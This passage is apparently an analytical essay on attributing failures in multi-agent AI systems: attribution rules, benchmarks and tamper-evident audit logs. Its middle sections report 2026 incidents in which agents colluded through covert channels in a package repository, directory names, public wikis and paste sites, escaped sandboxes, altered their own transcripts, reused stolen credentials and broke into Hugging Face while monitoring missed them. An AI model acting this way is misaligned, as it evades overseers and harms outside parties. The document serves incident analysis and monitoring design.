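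A verifier's responsibility is harder to decide. Suppose agent C must reject any payment order that rests on unconfirmed information about a supplier, but it approves B's order on Tuesday. Under Pei's rules, the root cause lies earlier and C is at most a contributing factor. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes a failure to the earliest point at which it becomes inevitable. The company could still recover until C approved the order, so C is responsible under this rule.

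Replaying the run with changes can't settle this disagreement. The failure occurs if and only if B produces a bad order and C misses it. Correcting either error prevents the failure, so both pass the usual test for a cause. Pei's rule selects B, where the error entered, while Chen and colleagues' rule selects C, the last safeguard that should have stopped it.

The choice of rule affects any statistics the company compiles from these attributions. Under Pei's rules, C might approve bad orders every week and almost never be named as the responsible actor, which would make a poor safeguard look reliable. Under the other rule, B could keep producing bad orders while C was held responsible for all of them. It is better to record both the bad order and its approval, and to state which rule was used to attribute responsibility.

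Neither rule can trace a failure to someone outside the log. In the original invoice case, A ran `reconcile.py`, a script that somebody had left in the folder. Cai and colleagues note that attackers sometimes poison a document outside the application, so only the later harm can be observed from inside it. They also note that existing attribution methods stop at the faulty agent or its owner. Without a record of who wrote `reconcile.py`, an attribution would probably stop at A.

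### Can anyone find the responsible agent from a log?

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a language model can find the agent and step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs in which experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports that 126 runs come from teams of agents assembled by software and average 8.7 steps, while the other 58 come from teams designed by people and average 51.6 steps. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies the labelled agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step.

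*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original step-level results were 25.5% on the first set and 8.8% on the second. Naming the agent is much easier, because there are fewer agents than steps. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read the whole log of each run from the human-designed teams and named the right agent in 59.8% of runs and the right step in 6.9%. A company that used only the agent-level score might replace the right agent's instructions without fixing the actual mistake.

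Scores have since risen, and there are harder tests. Chen and colleagues' *TraceElephant* has 220 failed runs with full inputs and outputs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failures, averaging 156 steps, in *LongRCA Bench*. Pei is a corresponding author of that benchmark, which likewise attributes a failure to a defective instruction rather than to its faithful execution. *Who&When Pro* is larger but artificial. Its developers replayed the start of a successful run and injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept the result only if the run then failed.

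On the original benchmark, some of the best results come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and from *FALAT* (2026), which searches the dependencies between steps. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple ranking model on labelled failures. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, compared large models with small ones that they had trained for the job. These are among the highest scores from 2026:

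| Benchmark | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, software-assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% | *Adaptive Influence Graphs* |
| Who&When, human-designed teams | 73.0% | 29.1% | *FALAT* |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | At least 77.5% | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 70.8% | 38.4% (a different method) | Su and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | 51.1% | 24.1% | Zhang and colleagues |

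On the human-designed teams, several other methods reached 29.3% (17 of the 58 runs). The 51.1% in the last row is also only 10.8 points above the 40.3% that would come from always naming the most common culprit in each of the benchmark's five sources, although that rule uses the answers to find out which culprit is most common.

Experiments support keeping better records of actors. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the log, accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step where it went wrong fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that at least 21% of the original Who&When failures were impossible to attribute reliably from the agents' outputs alone. Luo and colleagues used handoffs and repeated content to select what the model should read. Their method located steps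 slightly more accurately than the best of ten other methods, while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

### How far the labels fix the answer

The same method can score very differently depending on where the labels came from. Duan and colleagues' model scored 90.9% on injected errors and 27.1% on TraceElephant's natural failures. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the injected runs were also shorter (about 6 records each, compared with 27) and there were more of them to train and test on (6,257, compared with 218). Even so, 90.9% is not a reasonable estimate of how the model would score on real incidents.

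Naagarajan and Streif found that always choosing the last step as the decisive one, without reading the run, matched the labelled step in 67% to 96% of their failures. In most of these runs, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable. No step had made failure unavoidable, so the labelling rule marked the step where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. When they replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). On those 66, choosing the last step did little better than chance.

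They propose reporting a method's gain over the best rule that looks only at position:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best positional rule}.$$

None of the tested methods showed a gain on the failures where agents gave up. Several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data, so some of the field's progress is real.

People also disagree about which role and step were responsible for a failure. In LongRCA Bench, before experts resolved the differences, pairs of annotators agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and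 56.1% by only one.

In and colleagues conclude that failures often have several reasonable explanations and that benchmarks simply assume a single culprit. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code. Their argument is partly persuasive, but they deliberately gave the experts no guidance on what a correct run looks like, which must have increased the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used a stricter rule and got fairly good agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A clear rule can therefore make labels more consistent, but partly by deciding cases like agent C's in advance.

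These benchmarks mostly concern failed tasks. Finding who opened a forbidden file can be much easier, because opening it is the violation and a good log names the process. Deciding who caused the process to open it still raises the same problems as before. The company should therefore store attributions separately from events. Pei's draft does this with a diagnosis record that cites the original events and can show whether a person has reviewed the conclusion.

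### Treating a group as one actor

Some failures can't be seen in the record of any single run. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks for a summary of sales. The agent reads the sales data and customer records, then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. If four sub-agents had each done one of these steps, no single sub-agent's record would show the path from the pay table to the channel. Mishra and Sharad let an investigator query a delegation and all its descendants as a unit, which would show that path.

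The hard part is choosing the group. Grouping by delegation would separate A and B. Grouping by use of the shared store would put them together, along with every other agent that reads it. Grouping by model version would combine runs that never had any contact. Copies of one model may behave alike because they are copies, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of coordination. A run that changes course after receiving something from another run, as B did after reading A's note, is better evidence. Even then, the influence went one way, and nothing suggests that A and B had a common plan. The same caution applies to the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated in the OpenAI incidents.

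A group entry can be true in a sense and still hide what each member did. "The finance agents used payroll data to reorder payments" doesn't show that only A's script opened the file and only B changed the order. Each agent's part is hard to reconstruct later. *AgentSoV* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on a benchmark where several agents can be at fault. The model's first choice was a faulty agent 67.9% of the time, but it identified the exact set of faulty agents only 8.3% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing (9.0%). The paper's own method, which models how errors spread between agents, identified the exact set 46.8% of the time. The BLAME benchmark in *POIROT* (2026) requires a separate verdict of fault or no fault on every agent, so several can be at fault without being merged into a group. An answer counts as correct only if every verdict is correct.

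It is therefore safer to log actors individually and group them during analysis. An analyst can combine the records of ten runs to find ten payments just under the limit, but can't separate a single entry for "the payments group" back into ten. Analysts should state the rule for each group, such as "all runs under delegation d-7" or "all runs that read `/shared/s17.txt`", so that readers can judge how closely its members are connected.

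People treat some groups, such as companies, as actors, partly because a company has ways of making decisions and someone is accountable for those decisions. A and B have no such arrangement. Their employer gave both of them access to the shared store and set no rule about what A could write there. Blaming "the agents" as a group would draw attention away from the people who made that choice.

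## What counts as an interaction, and the OpenAI incidents of 2026

Agent A wrote a file on Monday, and agent B read it on Tuesday. A never sent B a message, so whether the company's log contains an interaction between them depends on what counts as one.

The narrowest rule counts only messages that agents send through an official tool. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to start sub-agents and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool. Every call to such a tool has a sender, a recipient and a text, so the messages are easy to count reliably. Under this rule, A and B had no interaction. That is correct for messages sent through the tool, but an auditor could easily take it to mean that the agents did not interact at all.

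A wider rule counts every write by one actor that another actor later reads. Let each write $w$ and each read $r$ have an actor $a$, an object $o$ (such as a file, a database row or a web page) and a time $t$. The rule collects the pairs

$$J = \{(w, r) : o_w = o_r,\ a_w \neq a_r,\ t_w < t_r\}.$$

Database programmers call this operation a join because it matches rows from two tables on a shared field. If a later write replaces the whole object before the read, the result should leave out the pair containing the earlier write.

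Suppose the company's shared store also holds a package cache, so that a code library that one agent downloads is there for the others. Suppose too that agent D writes a weekly report. The log might contain these entries:

| Time | Run | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:02 | A-31 | Write | `/shared/cache/pandas.whl` |
| Monday 10:14 | A-31 | Write | `/shared/s17.txt` |
| Monday 10:15 | A-31 | Read | `/shared/s17.txt` |
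| Tuesday 09:01 | B-12 | Read | `/shared/cache/pandas.whl` |
| Tuesday 09:03 | B-12 | Read | `/shared/s17.txt` |
| Tuesday 16:30 | D-5 | Read | `/shared/cache/pandas.whl` |

The join excludes A's reading of its own note and returns three pairs. One connects A to B through the note. The other two connect A to B and A to D through the library, which A downloaded but did not write.

### False positives from shared caches

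With more agents, the cache soon produces far more pairs than the note. If one agent downloads 40 library files and 19 others each read all of them, the join returns 760 pairs from the cache and one from A's note. Excluding the cache directory to shorten the list would be a mistake, because OpenAI's agents put their messages in a package cache.

Filtering by content is safer. The library that A downloaded should be identical to the file its publisher released, so their hashes will match. The note matches no published file. This filter removes all 760 library pairs and keeps the note. It would also keep a library that an agent had altered.

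But an agent can also put a message in a file's name, and another agent can read it by listing the directory, without opening any files. Catching this requires counting a listing as a read of every name in it. This multiplies the false pairs again, since an agent that lists a directory of 1,000 names produces up to 1,000 pairs even if it acts on only one of them. A single listing of the top level of the OpenAI agents' main message board had reached 14 megabytes within a day.

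Some requests that look like reads are also writes. One group of OpenAI's agents requested web pages with made-up names through the package repository. The repository stored the names, and other agents read them there. If a log labels every request as a read, the join has no write to match to the other agents' reads.

The join also fails if different actors share a name in the log. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credentials for the repository, so the write and the read in a pair would have had the same account name. The condition $a_w \neq a_r$ would then have discarded the pairs that mattered. The log needs a run identifier on each write and read.

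How much the false positives matter depends on what the agents are allowed to do. A and B are allowed to share notes, so someone has to judge whether a particular note was proper. If a company claims that its runs are isolated, one pair containing text that an agent composed is enough to refute it.

### Whether the reader used what it read

A dependency edge records that one event relied on another, which a write–read pair alone does not establish. An edge from A's note to B's payment order would mean that the note influenced the order. Pei's parent events can record such an edge. Yu and colleagues removed dependency edges, among other kinds of evidence, from their paired runs.

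The company could look for a mention of the note in B's reasoning, or for information in B's order that B could have learned only from the note. It could also rerun B several times with and without the note and compare the orders. Reruns give better evidence, but they are impractical for long incidents that involve outside services.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attempted something similar for tens of thousands of messages. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had a language model search the agents' transcripts for the most important messages that each agent wrote and read. A read counted only if the agent did something with the message, and the model scored each read from 1 to 5 by how much the agent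 then changed its behaviour. The investigators matched these reads to the corresponding writes.

At the height of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, more than half of the messages on the agents' board concerned the attack. Among the messages that GPT-5.6 Sol rated as highly important, the share was about 90%. These ratings are rough, because GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Some of the agents under investigation also ran on that model.

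Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a link. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which no other agent used. About five hours later, a second agent also created a mailbox. In its reasoning, it described this as a possible new convention, and METR concludes that it probably hadn't copied the first agent. Later, another agent inspected a third agent's mailbox and created a similar one seven minutes after the third agent's had appeared. An analyst who looked only at the order of events might have recorded a link in both cases.

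An interaction between agents can also be mistaken for independent discoveries. The agent that started the main board wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but the others had actually found its board.

Dependency edges can also lead to actions that an agent decided not to take. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this, and the first agent dropped the idea. A log of completed actions would contain the two messages but no later event for an edge to point to. An investigator would have to link the veto to the reasoning in which the first agent decided against the email.

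Dependency edges let an investigator follow contamination, meaning improper information that passes from one agent to the next. If A's note is based on payroll data that A had no right to use, B's payment order has the same problem, and so might a report that D bases on the order. Investigators can follow every write–read pair forward from the note to find all the later events that the recorded channels could have contaminated, or follow only confirmed dependency edges to find the events whose contamination they can establish. The true number of contaminated events is probably between these two counts.

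In the OpenAI incident, contamination spread between runs and between models. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them to the board, where agents in later evaluations could use them. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. Nobody had addressed a message to those agents. A log of the official tool would not show this interaction, but joining the logs from all the evaluations over several days would.

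Even that join would miss one route of influence. OpenAI replaced the repository on 6 July, which cleared the board, but agents started a new one two days later. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the model behind the new board had been in training while the old board existed, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. The old board could therefore have influenced the new one through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without a later agent reading any file. To include this route, a record would have to link each model to the training runs that produced it.

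### The package-repository incident

The incident began with agents that couldn't finish their tasks. In training runs and later in ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit flaws in software, OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox. Most agents were supposed to work alone, and many weren't allowed to access the internet. They could install code packages through Artifactory, a repository that OpenAI hosted internally. Agents used it to leave messages for one another and later found ways to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

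The table combines information from OpenAI's technical report, the company's summary (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026) and METR's investigation. Where OpenAI doesn't categorize an event, the third column gives the kind of entry the act left in the repository.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Category in the record | Who saw it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent left a note asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own. | Files in a package repository | Other agents; OpenAI mentions no staff | No staff conclusion reported |
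| Around 26 May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission. | Not stated | An internal team | Not stated |
| 27 June | Activity in the research network looked like a scan for open connections. | Port sweep, in an alert from a security tool | On-call responders | ExploitGym agents were using the repository as a message board and a route through the network, but the run didn't need to stop |
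| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the repository unavailable. | Outage, then a security incident | Incident responders | An intruder had administrator-level control of the repository, which they then took offline and rebuilt |
| 8 July | Agents started a new board and put messages in the names of directories. | Directories in a package cache | Other agents; OpenAI mentions no staff | No staff conclusion reported |
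| 19 July | Accounts connected with the repository made unusual requests. | Unusual identity-related calls, in an alert from a security tool | Security staff | ExploitGym agents were responsible; a day later, staff found the link to Hugging Face |

The May notes were plain requests, such as "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI had given the agents the credentials they needed to post the notes, so they didn't have to break into anything. The earliest agent file that OpenAI has found in the repository dates from 20 April, three weeks before the first message.

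After the July outage, responders removed the shared credentials from new workloads and blocked the paths that the agents had used to gain control. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were writing to each other again.

OpenAI and METR appear to date the start of the new main board differently. OpenAI puts the first write at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and METR puts the first message at about 23:00. METR says the agent created test directories and realised about seven hours later that it could use their names to ask for help. So OpenAI is probably dating the board from the first directory, and METR from the first message.

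### How large was the exchange?

From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

The figure of 70,000 depends on what counts as a message. The part of the repository that held the board contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the agents' usual marker for a message. Most of those 1.2 million were fragments of roughly 6,000 files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the files, METR had about 63,000 other messages and some entries it couldn't classify. A separate count from the transcripts reached about 110,000, probably in large part because it included messages that agents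 tried but failed to post.

METR also did an initial inspection of the 18.8 million entries without the marker and judged that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use of the repository. Most came from agents trying to cheat on their tasks in other ways.

The choice of search terms still mattered after OpenAI knew about the attack. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack, but it could trace only three of those to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search. For the investigators' final visit, OpenAI searched instead for the board's address together with the "zz" marker and found 1,196 transcripts.

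METR repeated the test on 100 messages using the combined set of about 1,300. It found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. So searching for a shared object found a much larger share of the participants than searching for signs of harm, though it required knowing which object to search for.

The agents also could not rely on the name attached to a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent apologised for accidentally impersonating another and triggering an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. A reader could use the signatures to check that two messages came from the same key holder, which was impossible using the repository's own accounts. At least one agent acted on a signed message without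 checking the signature.

### Which failures were unrecorded, unclassified or unreviewed?

METR estimates that its transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. The rest is missing mainly because containers (the agents' working environments) reset or transcripts ended early. Agents also communicated in other parts of the repository and on outside services, and some altered tool results in their own transcripts. But investigators had the text of most messages and could identify the author of nearly every message in a random sample.

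The May notes and the July directories were unclassified failures. Their contents were in the repository, but they looked like the normal files and directories of a package store. Agents could create the July directories with the same minimal permissions they needed to install packages. A rule that flagged only refused requests or stolen passwords would not have been triggered.

The late-May observation is closer to an unreviewed failure. An internal team saw an agent using the board, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the July response. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team reported this, or to whom. If the observation never led to a report or an alert, the term "unreviewed" doesn't quite fit, because an unreviewed failure has at least been flagged.

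The 27 June alert is the hardest to classify. Its category was a port sweep, which does not indicate communication, but the responders recognised the message board and still advised that the run could continue. The alert counts as unreviewed only if "understood" includes understanding how serious the activity was. Otherwise, the responders misjudged activity that the log had shown clearly enough.

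On 5 July, responders correctly recorded and acted on the loss of administrator control. Other responders had identified the agents' communication through the board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge still didn't know about it, and the failure remained unreviewed. The repair cleared the board only as a side effect, and OpenAI allowed evaluations to resume without dealing with the agents' use of it.

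The 19 July alert worked, but it came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after the alert about its systems. Each company had part of the record, and they made the connection when credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files turned out to be ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

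The transcripts contained the most explicit evidence. One agent's reasoning included the words "Shared Artifactory cache is a covert mailbox among agents". The failure stayed unclassified because OpenAI's monitors for agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

### Vocabulary, organisation and safeguards

Better categories would probably have helped. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its traditional incident categories, and it is now making unauthorised coordination between agents or runs a reason to escalate an alert. If that rule had existed in June, the responders' own description of a message board would have been enough to involve other teams.

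But a lack of vocabulary can't explain everything, because some staff did recognise the board. OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. From 27 June onwards, the company's organisation seems the better explanation, because the people who knew about the board didn't treat it as a reason to stop, and some of those who later approved the restart didn't know about it.

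OpenAI also emphasises the safeguards that were missing from its research environment. It tested several of them after the incident:

- With the system prompt and agent software that it uses in products, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold.
- A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
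- The monitoring of agents' reasoning that OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

These results make it plausible that production safeguards would have detected the attack, and METR thinks OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests would probably have blocked many of the actions. But OpenAI describes some of the experiments as preliminary and gives no false-alarm rate for them. It also used knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors when it reviewed past runs, so claims about its current monitoring don't establish what its July system would have caught.

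OpenAI disabled filters that block hacking because they would have prevented it from measuring how well the models could hack. But a monitor that only observes and raises alerts could have run without affecting the scores, as long as nobody stopped a run over a false alarm.

An alert would still have needed a competent response. The June alert reached people who investigated it and identified the board, but the run continued. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

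### The wiki incident

In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents used a public website in much the same way. DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were working on some kind of web-research benchmark and had controlled access to the web. They could reach the wiki without escaping a sandbox, and anyone could edit it.

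The agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak. In June, they began to address one another and share answers and ways around restrictions. Business Today (2026) reports that the wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for six weeks. When agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they created backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ".

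Agents on the package-repository board also began their messages with "zz", but METR believes they did so because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. The shared prefix shows why similar habits don't establish contact, since both groups had found a way to use sorting to their advantage.

Researchers outside OpenAI reconstructed the exchange without the company's logs, using the wiki's edit history, which still contained the pages the moderator had deleted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) names the researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale Collective. They published their report on 4 September.

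News reports give different totals for the exchange:

| Count | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| More than 15,000 edits | Reuters |
| Roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki | SiliconANGLE |
| Roughly 18,000 posts in total | tbreak, from the researchers' report |

The first figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the others. The 17,000 and 18,000 figures may differ because one covers only DseWiki and the other covers several wikis, since the agents had tried to edit more than one. But Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) assigns all 18,000 to DseWiki, so this explanation is uncertain. Edits and posts may also be different units, because an agent can revise one message several times. "About 15,000 to 18,000 edits or posts" is a fair summary.

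These totals don't show how many agents there were. Ars Technica reports 3,700 distinct names, but the agents chose their own names, so one agent could have used several or shared a name with others. The totals also don't show how many write–read interactions there were, because an edit history records who wrote a page but not who read it. The replies do show that agents read some of the messages.

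For the moderator, this was an unclassified failure. The moderator could see every surviving edit, and "spam" was a reasonable category for thousands of strange posts on a quiet wiki. But the moderator had no access to the agents' instructions, which would have shown that the agents weren't supposed to post there.

OpenAI's position is less clear. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the board and shut the agents down. The article also cites Reuters' interviews with unnamed employees who said they had known about the incident for weeks. If so, the failure had been recorded and classified inside OpenAI by then, regardless of what the company told the public.

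In September, after the researchers' report appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and called it a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. In a statement quoted by CTech, it said its disclosure practices "need to expand". It also promised a framework for reporting such cases. If a company classifies such incidents as misalignment but publishes only security breaches, anyone who counts its published incidents will find none of this type.

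### Paste services, file hosts and other sites

Agents left text in many places besides the wiki. OpenAI found that in the Hugging Face attack, agents returned results through public paste services, which are websites where anyone can post text and share its address. They also used a customer's account on an unnamed storage platform to store credentials, files and responses from other services. Some instructions and results passed through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself.

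Outside researchers found similar behaviour by the agents that were allowed to use the web. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, where agents worked together on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also made close to 30 edits to a schoolteacher's chemistry wiki, adding links to help each other. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites.

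In one case the agents may have published information without writing a page. They requested a news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and the requests contained their queries for crime data and somebody's access key. The university's public statistics page then displayed those requests. As with the made-up page names in the package repository, a log that classed web requests as reads would not have recorded this as publishing. Nolan's account doesn't establish that another agent read these entries, so they are evidence only of a possible channel, not a completed interaction.

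A company can't fully join writes to reads on sites like these, because another organisation holds the record of who read what. It can log the address and contents of every request its own agents send, including text inside the address, and which run sent it. Those logs will show the connection if two of its agents later use the same page, but only the write if the reader belongs to someone else. For agents that aren't supposed to publish anything, the write alone should raise an alert.

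## Who writes the record, what is kept and what the law requires

The researchers who reconstructed the wiki exchange had an edit history that neither OpenAI nor its agents had written. Most companies have no such outside record. The agent software writes their logs, which they store on their own machines and keep mainly to help engineers fix problems.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) distinguishes this kind of debugging trace from an audit log. The same party usually writes and reads a debugging trace and has no reason to deceive itself, so it does little harm if an engineer edits the trace or deletes it after a week. Someone else has to be able to trust an audit log, possibly in a dispute where the company would benefit from changing it. If supplier 17 sues over its late payment, the company's word will be weak evidence that nobody edited A's trajectory.

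### What a hash chain proves

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. Whoever administers the storage may still be able to alter or remove entries, so a reader has to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each entry carries a hash calculated from its own content and the hash of the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a system that uses the standard function SHA-256. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, written in a fixed format, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text, then

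$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Here is a chain of three entries from the invoice case, with invented four-character codes in place of the real 64-character ones:

```
start value                                         0000
1  A ran reconcile.py         hash(0000 + entry 1) = 7d2a
2  A wrote /shared/s17.txt    hash(7d2a + entry 2) = c91f
3  B read /shared/s17.txt     hash(c91f + entry 3) = 05be
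```

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "A wrote /shared/list.txt". The new text gives a different hash, say `3e64`, which doesn't match the stored `c91f`. Replacing the stored hash doesn't hide the change, because entry 3 depends on `c91f`. The editor would also have to recalculate entry 3, and the chain would then no longer end in `05be`.

That last mismatch matters only if someone the editor doesn't control has kept a copy of `05be`. Otherwise, as *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges of its own log, an administrator can rewrite the chain from any point and recalculate the rest. An administrator can also delete entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own.

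The remedy is to give the latest hash to another party at regular intervals. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one short code per batch of entries on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In their tests, this detected every edit, deletion and reordering. They think a blockchain is worth using only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust. The company in the invoice case could probably send the hash to its auditor every night, although someone could still rewrite the current day's entries before the hash was sent.

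Even with an outside copy, a hash chain proves only that nobody has changed an entry since that copy was made. An entry may have been false from the start, and other events may never have reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

Shaw tested how a log can lose entries without any tampering. The system he studied decides whether an agent may make a tool call, and it writes each decision to a hash chain before answering. In five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk, then made it crash. Seven decisions that agents had already received disappeared, yet every chain still passed verification. With the safer setting, 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault lost no decision that an agent had received. The safer setting was slower, and one customer's log could handle a median of only 58.5 decisions per second on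 the test laptop.

In the complete logs, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting, and 287 more never arrived. The log contains an "allow" for some calls that never ran. Auditors of company accounts test separately for occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies both tests to agents. Shaw's late decisions would fail the occurrence test if someone read them as actions, and the seven lost ones fail the completeness test.

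### Collecting a second record

To test completeness, a company needs a record that the agent doesn't write, made at a point every relevant action must pass through. In Zhao's example, a law firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window. The mail gateway shows that the email was sent, but the authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no approval covering it. If the server's log is complete for that period, the email contradicts the firm's claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email at the gateway to an approval.

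In the invoice case, the company could compare the agents' log with the file server's record. If the server recorded fourteen openings of the payroll file and the agents and staff account for only thirteen, one opening is missing from their logs. If A's log contains a read that the server did not record, either the log entry is false or the server's record is incomplete.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that entry 42 is missing. This works only on channels that have a recorder. A script that opens a payroll file directly would leave no gap in any recorder's numbering.

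The agents must also be unable to change the second record. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to edit or delete messages on their board, but it found no case of them succeeding. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the repository. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents materially altered the board but can't rule it out.

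### Observed, self-reported and derived

A log can mix entries from a file monitor with an agent's account of its own work. Pei's draft lets a producer of records attach one of three labels to a piece of evidence:

| Label | What it means in practice | Example from the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Some component recorded the event as it happened | The monitor recorded that Python opened `payroll.csv` |
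| Self-reported | The agent described its own actions or reasons | A wrote, "I used only the files in the folder" |
| Derived | A person or program inferred it from other records | An analyst concluded that A's note changed B's payment order |

Without these labels, a search for "files used" might return A's statement alongside the monitor's entry as if they were equally good evidence. Pei recommends that investigators give more weight to observed events and requires diagnosis software to treat agents' explanations as untrusted. An agent might hide a failure, blame another agent, or include instructions aimed at the model that reads the log.

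The label is optional in the draft, and an "observed" event can still contain false information. The output of `reconcile.py` is an observed event because the agent software recorded it, but the script could have printed a false statement about where the names came from. It is worth recording which component made the observation and whether the agent could influence it.

### The model's reasoning as evidence

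Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI relies on this text to find misconduct. After the incident, the company reviewed reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs, and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model with access to tools.

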